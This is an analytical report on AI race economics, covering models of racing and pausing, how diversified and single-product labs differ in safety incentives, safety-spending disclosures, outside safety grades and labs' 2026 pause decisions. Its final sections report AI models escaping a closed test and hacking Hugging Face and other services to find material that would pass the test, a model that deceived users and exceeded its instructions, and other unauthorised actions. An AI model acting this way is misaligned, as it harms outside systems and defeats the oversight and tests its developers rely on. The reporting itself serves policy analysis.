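For example, suppose a catastrophe would destroy a lab's existing business, worth $100 billion, and the winner of the race would gain another $100 billion if all went well. The lab's rivals will build AGI whether or not it joins the race, with a 60% chance of catastrophe. On average, the winner would lose $60 billion and gain $40 billion, but a lab that stayed out would also lose $60 billion. If the lab has a one in three chance of winning, joining the race adds about $13 billion to its expected value.

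A diversified company with $300 billion to lose in the same catastrophe would lose $180 billion on average whether or not it races. Racing still adds $13 billion, so its other businesses make no difference to the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a catastrophe both sides would suffer cancels out of the choice to race.

That is true only if joining the race leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If one more competitor raised that chance from 60% to 65%, the pure-play lab would still gain about $7 billion by racing, but the diversified company would lose about $3 billion and stay out. So owning other businesses makes a firm more careful about risk it adds itself, but not about risk that rivals will create anyway.

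In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous.

This result complicates the argument that a rich parent can pay for safety. Advertising profits might make a race between two or three developers safer and a crowded race more dangerous. The result is only a rough guide, because it concerns resources for every firm rather than for one firm with a rich parent.

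### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

The pressure to hurry depends on the first-mover advantage, which is what a firm gains by releasing a product before its competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of this advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the model. A lab with the best model can use it to speed up its own research. Customers who have built their work around one AI system find it hard to switch. Other economists think the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get the same data or where extra data soon stops helping.

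Choi and colleagues model two identical firms, each with a product that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it first and decide later whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe product loses money and then withdraws it. If both firms release now, they split the market. If only one releases now and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

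Suppose there is a 20% chance that the products are unsafe, and that they share the same flaws. The market is worth $1 billion in each of two periods, an unsafe product costs a lone seller $5 billion, and a firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market. Testing would catch any flaw. The formulas from Choi and colleagues give these average profits for a firm:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
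|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $400 million | $160 million |
| Firm releases now | $440 million | $300 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested products and earn $300 million each. If both had waited, each would have earned $400 million. If an early release secured only 60% of the market, each firm would earn more by waiting, whatever its rival did.

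This could favour diversified companies, because a company that can add AI to products people already use may lose less by releasing late. It may also lose more from a bad release. Suppose an unsafe product would cost it $6 billion instead of $5 billion, because some customers would abandon its other products. It would then earn $240 million by releasing first, compared with $400 million if both firms waited. But once its rival releases, it would earn $200 million by releasing too and $160 million by waiting.

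The diversified company therefore waits only as long as it expects its rival to wait. In this example, it would keep waiting after a rival's release only if an unsafe product would cost it more than $6.4 billion. Choi and colleagues call the same behaviour between identical firms a race driven by the "fear of missing out." Google acted similarly when it held back LaMDA, then hurried to launch Bard after ChatGPT appeared.

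Competition can also reduce firms' profits by making them release too late. If tests are unreliable, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and see what goes wrong. Suppose the products have a 27% chance of being unsafe, and testing catches only 70% of unsafe ones. A firm that released first would lose $36 million on average, while the one that waited would gain $146 million from what it learned. Each firm therefore waits for the other, and together they earn about $42 million instead of the $110 million they would earn if one released first.

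That delay may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do enough harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. But a firm must survive a rival's accident to learn from it, so this reason for waiting does not apply to the worst disasters.

### When a firm would stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when competing firms would stop developing AI. In their model, two identical firms improve their technology, and each earns more as its own improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the hazard, the rate at which a disaster happens if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops development cannot restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears.

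Fudenberg and Koh prove that a firm whose rival has already stopped should stop too when the proportional growth of its profit falls to the hazard, the risk that continued work causes a disaster that permanently ends its profit. If the hazard is 10% a year, a firm whose profit would grow by 8% a year should stop. The discount rate doesn't affect this rule, because another month of work would raise profit in every later year but risk losing all of it, and discounting affects the gain and the loss equally.

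If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where this rule would make it stop, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will immediately stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh count only profits from AI. To include a diversified company, their rule needs one change, because progress in AI can affect the other businesses and a disaster may destroy them. With the rival stopped, the company continues when:

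yearly gain in total profit / yearly profit that a disaster would destroy > hazard

Suppose AI earns a firm $10 billion a year, and another year of progress would raise that by $2 billion. The hazard is 10% a year. A diversified company earns another $30 billion a year from its other businesses.

| Firm | Yearly gain, $ billion | Profit a disaster would destroy, $ billion | Growth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
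| Pure-play lab | 2 | 10 | 20% | Continue |
| Diversified, other profits destroyed | 2 | 40 | 5% | Stop |
| Diversified, other profits survive | 2 | 10 | 20% | Continue |
| Diversified, other profits destroyed, AI takes 1 a year from them | 1 | 40 | 2.5% | Stop |
| Diversified, other profits destroyed, AI protects 3 a year of them | 5 | 40 | 12.5% | Continue |

The company is more cautious than the lab only if a disaster would destroy enough of its other profits. If a disaster would destroy none of them, the company makes the same decision as the lab. In this example, the company stops if a disaster would destroy at least a third of those profits, or $20 billion a year.

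The last two rows add the effects of existing profits on innovation. When better AI takes customers from the company's own search engine, the replacement effect gives the company more reason to stop improving its AI. If an active rival would take those customers unless the company keeps improving its AI, the pre-emption effect can outweigh the incentive to stop, even with everything the company has at stake.

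The 12.5% in that last row understates the pressure to continue, because the rule assumes that the company can end the risk by stopping. If a company level with an active rival stops, the rival keeps advancing and the risk stays the same. The company would lose customers without becoming any safer, so it would continue for almost any gain.

A race between the first two firms in the table would also continue for as long as the lab wanted. Suppose the diversified company stops at once because of its $30 billion of other profits, but the lab continues until its profit growth falls to 10% a year. If the lab's profit keeps rising by $2 billion a year, it reaches that point after five years, with a profit of $20 billion. Over those five years, a hazard of 10% a year gives a 39% chance of disaster.

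### Slowing down together

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange. Hassabis works for a diversified company and Amodei runs a single-product lab, but they gave much the same answer.

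A firm may not know whether its rival has really stopped racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, slow detection can make it rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, since a firm that stops first waits less time for the other to follow. But if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, faster detection can hurt, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both may wait.

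In a newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of that knowledge. Firms can race, or they can hold their AI at the level of safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

What happens depends on the hazard. Suppose that a year of development at full speed would raise a firm's own profit by about 20% and lower its rival's by about 10%, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI could. With a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formulas give two cutoffs:

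| Hazard per year when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each still prefers to race if it expects the other to race. If the leader slows down and its rival does not, the leader gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one example from the paper, slowing down until the rival caught up would leave the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing at once. The same slowdown would leave the leader better off than racing if the rival responded by pacing too.

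Even in the top range, restraint depends on starting early enough. A leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge may keep racing, because it would have to pause for a long time to let that knowledge catch up. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm whose rivals can see only its released models can build a large lead in private before they respond.

In this model, a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Owning other businesses that a disaster would destroy should have a similar effect, because the firm would lose those too.

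But when the two firms can earn different profits and hazards are not too high, Fudenberg and Koh find that lasting restraint is possible only if each firm would do better by pacing than by racing. A diversified company with a great deal at stake therefore could not sustain a slower race with a pure-play lab that preferred to go fast. The lab likewise could not sustain one with a diversified company whose other businesses would survive a disaster.

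### How much one lab's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one lab slowing down and all of them slowing down. In the model, three labs develop AI from when it can automate the programming of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Getting there early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but rapid progress leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three.

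| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule maximises the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what real labs do or of how dangerous AI is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50%.

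The labs race faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds. These figures average 65%. The average falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, so the contest is the main cause of racing only when the danger is high.

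One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's example, if a single lab cut its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if all three labs followed it. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful conclusion from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a firm's convincing commitment to caution should make its competitors slow down too. In both models, rivals can respond by slowing down, but in Gan's example they still go far too fast.

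Of these models, Gan's comes closest to including other businesses. Every lab has an "enterprise value" that it keeps whether or not it wins the prize, but loses in a catastrophe. Labs race less when they have more to lose besides the prize. In the main example, the prize is worth three times one lab's enterprise value. When Gan makes the two equal, racing labs use only 8.4% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

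In that result, every lab has the same amount to lose. Gan's formula can also cover the case where one lab has more to lose than the others, as a lab with a diversified parent would. In the main example, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's total hazard over the period by at least 0.083. If one lab has ten times the enterprise value, its threshold falls to about 0.021, before accounting for the other labs' responses, so it would accept delays that its rivals would refuse.

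Even so, that lab would not make the race safe. Gan calculates that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68% if one lab spent only 10% on capability research, and to 52% if all three did. A diversified company could also increase the risk by keeping another competitor in the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four.

Gan also shows how safety work and racing can increase together. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects safety audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 to reduce risk without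 slowing the race.

This result is fairly extreme because labs in the model gain nothing from serving customers, so they give up that computing power easily. A real lab would lose revenue by doing so. Gan also fixes each lab's research share for the whole period, while real labs could slow down when they saw danger or speed up when a rival sped up.

### When everyone would lose everything

In a disaster that destroys the whole industry, a diversified company's advantage depends on how many of its other businesses survive. Human extinction would destroy all of them, so f would be one. In the earlier example, the diversified company would lose $3.5 trillion and the pure-play lab $1.5 trillion, so on paper the diversified company should be much more careful.

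But in an extinction, the owners of either company would also lose everything else they had, including their lives. A pension fund with 1% of its money in either company would lose the other 99% as well. Extinction is therefore equally bad for shareholders whichever company causes it. In a smaller disaster, their losses depend on which company they own and how much of it survives.

Nearly all of the loss would also fall on people outside both companies. If extinction would cost the world $1,000 trillion, a very conservative figure, the lab's value would make up 0.15% of the loss and the diversified company's value 0.35%. The diversified company would have more than twice as much reason to spend on safety, but either company would ignore nearly all of the harm if it cared only about its own value.

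## What AI companies disclose about their safety effort

The best direct figure on safety spending comes from Anthropic, a single-product lab. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three ways to track AI development, including how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

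The 6% is a share of research and development, so it excludes the computing power that serves customers. Anthropic called it a conservative estimate. The estimate also excluded work that improves both safety and capability, and the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses of Claude. When the company counted only the research that AI models carry out, safety's share was about 12%.

If the July week was typical, safety work accounted for 6% of Anthropic's $9.7 billion research computing bill for the first half of 2026, or about $580 million. But it may not have been typical, because a large training run would lower safety's share even if the safety team did as much work as usual. The budget is also growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.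 Safety spending could therefore rise steeply in dollars while its share fell.

### Six percent of what?

The share depends heavily on what one counts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a full disclosure. The lab uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for research that does little for capabilities, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 21% for serving customers. The other 7% is idle. Treating the research that does little for capabilities as safety research, the same lab could report any of these figures:

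| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety research | All computing power | 4% |
| Separate safety research | Research and development | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research, development and classifiers | 11% |
| Safety research, and a quarter of capability research because it also improves safety | Research and development | 29% |

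The second row is closest to Anthropic's method. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Depending on the row, the imaginary lab is either far from that target or close to it.

Anthropic encouraged other developers to publish similar information, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Research acceleration* (2026), is mainly about how much its researchers use coding agents.

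OpenAI has also said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes more to safety. OpenAI's figure is the extra computing needed to supervise other work, and Anthropic's estimate excludes at least some overhead of that kind.

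Even basic cost data are easier to find for single-product AI companies. The research group Epoch AI breaks down spending at the three companies for which it has enough data: Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three depend on their AI models, and the breakdown has no category for safety. Alphabet and Meta also publish audited accounts, but these combine AI with their other businesses. So if a diversified company doesn't publish the share of its spending that goes to safety, that is poor evidence that it spends little on it.

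### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it was based on the computing power the company had in 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that year, and the team was to get 20 units every year. If OpenAI's computing power tripled annually, it would reach 2,700 units in the fourth year, and the team's 20 units would be less than 1% of the total.

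The team does not seem to have received even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products.

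This is one case of a single-product lab failing to protect a safety budget. Such budgets are hard to protect because safety researchers need the same chips as other researchers and customers. Gan quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that its computing power is "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers, and that demand has historically exceeded supply. When chips are scarce, keeping a promise of computing power to the safety team reduces the company's sales or slows its next model. Google has the same problem on a larger scale, since its AI researchers compete for chips with its cloud customers and its own products.

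### Why the figures are hard to compare

Some safety work makes a model more useful. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method came out of research on making AI do what people intend, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. OpenAI could reasonably have counted the cost of this work as safety spending, product development or both.

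Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability research, because companies could otherwise relabel their work to escape a limit on it. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities. These broad definitions make sense for a rule meant to slow AI development, but they underestimate safety spending. They also make a company that builds safety into its main training process look worse than one that funds a separate safety team whose results nobody uses.

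Computing power is an incomplete measure of safety effort. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model does. A team that studies how a small model works internally may spend most of its budget on salaries, so a lab could devote 6% of its research computing to safety but a much larger share of its researchers.

Safety spending is also harder to compare when a company is diversified, because it can spread the cost of security over many products. Protecting a dangerous model from theft counts as safety spending, but much of the work is ordinary computer security. In 2021 Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, and Microsoft promised $20 billion. Suppose Gemini is one of twenty Google products that share $2 billion of security spending a year. Dividing the cost equally would assign $100 million to Gemini,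 while counting only what Google would save by closing Gemini might give a figure near zero. Anthropic, by contrast, has to assign almost all of its security costs to Claude.

This is partly an accounting problem, but the saving is also real, so a diversified company could be as safe as a single-product lab while spending less on security.

Outside auditors could settle some of these questions. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that companies should regularly report how they use their computing power and let third parties check. Dean and Larsen propose that each company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it does not count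 as capability research, and publish its estimated error rate.

They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check a limit on capability research, which uses 64% of computing power in their example. But if the 6% means six percentage points of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% that the example lab uses for safety research.

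### Grades from outside experts

Without comparable budgets, comparisons have to rely on less direct evidence. The broadest one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

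Anthropic scored highest at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. OpenAI scored closer to Google DeepMind, which belongs to a diversified company, than to Anthropic, the other large single-product lab.

The index measures safety practices rather than spending. It also rewards openness, so a company that did excellent work in private would score badly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, including whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

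All three leaders received a C+ for risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's biggest advantage over Google DeepMind was in governance and accountability, where it received a B and Google DeepMind a C-. This category covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both matter for safety, but neither is strong evidence of how much a company spends on it.

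### Papers and staff

Counts of published safety research depend on the definition of safety as much as budgets do. Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. They found 80 between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month from all three companies together. Strauss and colleagues, who also covered Meta, Microsoft and several universities, used a broader definition that includes topics such as bias. They classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as about safety or reliability.

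Counting papers gives a minor experiment the same weight as a widely used technique. The count also depends on how companies publish. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on its own websites, where a search of academic papers can miss it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Large companies with old research departments will tend to publish more papers on almost everything, so a high total may reflect their size.

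Staff numbers are even less consistent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In the same month, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. These figures suggest that safety staffing was falling at OpenAI and rising at Google DeepMind that year, but without a starting number for Google DeepMind, they don't show which team was larger.

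Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI at the end of 2023, over half of them full time. That is about 25 times Kokotajlo's count for OpenAI, but the two figures are not comparable measures of how seriously the companies took safety. Microsoft's includes work on issues such as fairness and privacy across a wide range of products, while Kokotajlo counted specialists in one kind of risk.

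A reorganisation can change how many safety teams a company reports without changing how much safety work it does. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into its generative AI group. They may have had more influence there because they worked alongside the people building the products, or less freedom to object. Either way, a count of Meta's dedicated safety teams would have fallen.

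Headcounts will probably become less useful as a measure of safety effort as AI does more of the research. International Business Times reports that in August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. A small safety team with plenty of computing power may now accomplish more than a large one without it.

### Safety reports

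Developers usually publish a document with each major model, called a system card or model card, that describes its abilities and the results of safety tests. A report that appears on the day of release shows that the company had at least finished writing up its tests. Several releases in 2025 drew attention because the report was late or missing:

| Model | Developer | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
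| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google described its March release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a safety report. Anthropic published a long report the day it released Claude Opus 4 that May. These well-known cases are not a fair sample, but they show that both single-product labs and diversified companies can publish safety reports late.

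Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model. The timing of these reports is therefore weaker evidence of a company's voluntary effort than it used to be. Their completeness and accuracy now matter more, but outsiders can rarely judge either.

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its reporting. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known about this disagreement.

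In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk. Any company in a close race has a similar reason to keep its evidence secret, whether or not it has other businesses.

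OpenAI has begun something similar. It announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such reviews bring problems to light, so they may make the labs that allow them look worse than secretive competitors. Counts of drug recalls can likewise penalize companies that find and report problems.

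Companies also publish reviews of their own work. Anthropic (2026) assessed its progress on AI safety in its *Public Benefit Report*, where its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

### Comparing the two kinds of company

The table combines the index scores with the few other figures available. Z.ai and the French company Mistral are pure-play developers, while Alibaba is diversified. DeepSeek is harder to classify because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, but it counts as pure-play here. The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. A dash means there is no usable figure.

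| Kind of company | Developer | Index score, summer 2026 | Safety share of research computing | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-play | Anthropic | 2.66 | About 6% | – |
| Pure-play | OpenAI | 2.28 | – | About 16 on long-term safety in 2024 |
| Pure-play | Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – |
| Pure-play | DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | – |
| Pure-play | Mistral | 0.33 | – | – |
| Diversified | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | – | Growing in 2024, total unclear |
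| Diversified | Meta | 1.32 | – | Central team dissolved in 2023 |
| Diversified | Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – |
| Diversified, with doubts | xAI | 0.65 | – | No evidence of a meaningful team |
| Diversified | Microsoft | Not graded | – | More than 400 on responsible AI in 2023 |

The single-product companies score 1.32 on average and the diversified ones 1.21, a gap of 0.11 points. The gaps within each group are far larger, with 2.33 points between Anthropic and Mistral among the single-product companies and 1.36 between Google DeepMind and xAI among the diversified ones. In a ranking of all nine companies, each group's average position is exactly fifth.

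Which group leads depends on how one classifies xAI. If it counted as a pure-play lab, the diversified companies would lead by 1.40 to 1.21.

Among the American-owned companies, the single-product labs score much higher. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33. Depending on one product might explain the gap, but five companies are too few to establish that. If the kind of company made no difference, these two labs would still take the top two places one time in ten. Adding Microsoft and Amazon to the index would help only a little, because even if Anthropic and OpenAI still came first and second, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 21.

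The companies also differ in ways other than diversification, and more data on the same companies could not separate the effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company in 2014, and they asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. These three companies may have scored highest more because of their founders than because of what else their owners sell. xAI does not fit this explanation, since Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded it.

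A company's home country probably matters too. Z.ai, which is pure-play, and Alibaba, which is diversified, are the two Chinese companies that are easiest to classify, and they have almost identical scores. The institute attributes both scores largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

The scores show that neither kind of company is always safer. Mistral, a pure-play company, has the lowest score, while Google DeepMind, part of a diversified company, outscores three of the five pure-play companies. But the scores don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. They also can't be used to test the earlier prediction that a diversified company might spend more on safety in total but less as a share of its value, because only one developer has published a share.

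Following one company as its ownership changes would avoid many of these problems. xAI merged with SpaceX between the winter 2025 edition, which gave it a D, and the summer 2026 edition, which gave it an F. This is weak evidence about the merger's effect, because over the same months xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people. Musk also controlled both companies before the merger, so it may have changed his incentives very little.

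## What the companies did when safety cost them time

A company can earn a good safety grade without missing a launch date, so decisions that delay its work are better evidence of how willing it is to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026 and explained them publicly.

| Date | Lab | What it gave up | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing: it withdrew a promise to pause | Pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace | OpenAI and Google already had similar escape clauses |
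| August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | Its models had hacked other companies, and a new one might be dangerously good at hacking | Anthropic said it did not need to pause |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October | The model deceived users and exceeded its instructions | Google released four models in seven weeks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks before its next big training run | Security and alignment | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

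### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more capable models. From 2023, the policy included a promise to pause training if the models became too capable for the company to control. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

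Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that a promise binding only Anthropic made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

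The race models support part of this argument, since one lab's restraint removes only some of the danger if its rivals don't slow down. But a lab that cared only about revenue could have made the same argument, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's motive.

Other companies had also left room to relax their safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had warned in February that its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That month, Google also dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and mentioned global competition for AI leadership in its explanation.

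Meta and Microsoft both published policies in February 2025 that promised to stop developing a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. As written, those promises were firmer than the policy Anthropic adopted a year later. They were also easier to make, because Microsoft relied mostly on OpenAI's models at the time and Meta's models were some way behind the best, while Anthropic was much closer to having to keep its promise when it gave it up.

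### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services.

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the attack. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the attack and Astra as reasons for a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

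OpenAI also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, and later resumed some of it under tighter controls, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). But smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026).

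The delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after it first announced a slowdown.

Anthropic made the opposite choice that August. It said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both had recently disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Both also depended on one product, so that dependence cannot explain why they reacted differently.

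The seriousness of the incidents may explain part of the difference. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test. In the other cases, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. However, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models took only two of the 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in its own tests of the two labs' models.

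OpenAI's written rules may also have contributed to the pause. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow down if a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and it had early evidence that Astra might. Anthropic had withdrawn its closest equivalent six months earlier. If the rule caused the pause, a written commitment can restrain a single-product lab for at least a few weeks. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause, and the next version might be stricter or looser.

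Meta disclosed a similar incident that month. A model it was developing reached the internet and hacked another company's system because an outside testing firm had set up the test incorrectly, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). If that was the whole cause, the obvious remedy was to fix the test rather than stop training.

### The model OpenAI dropped

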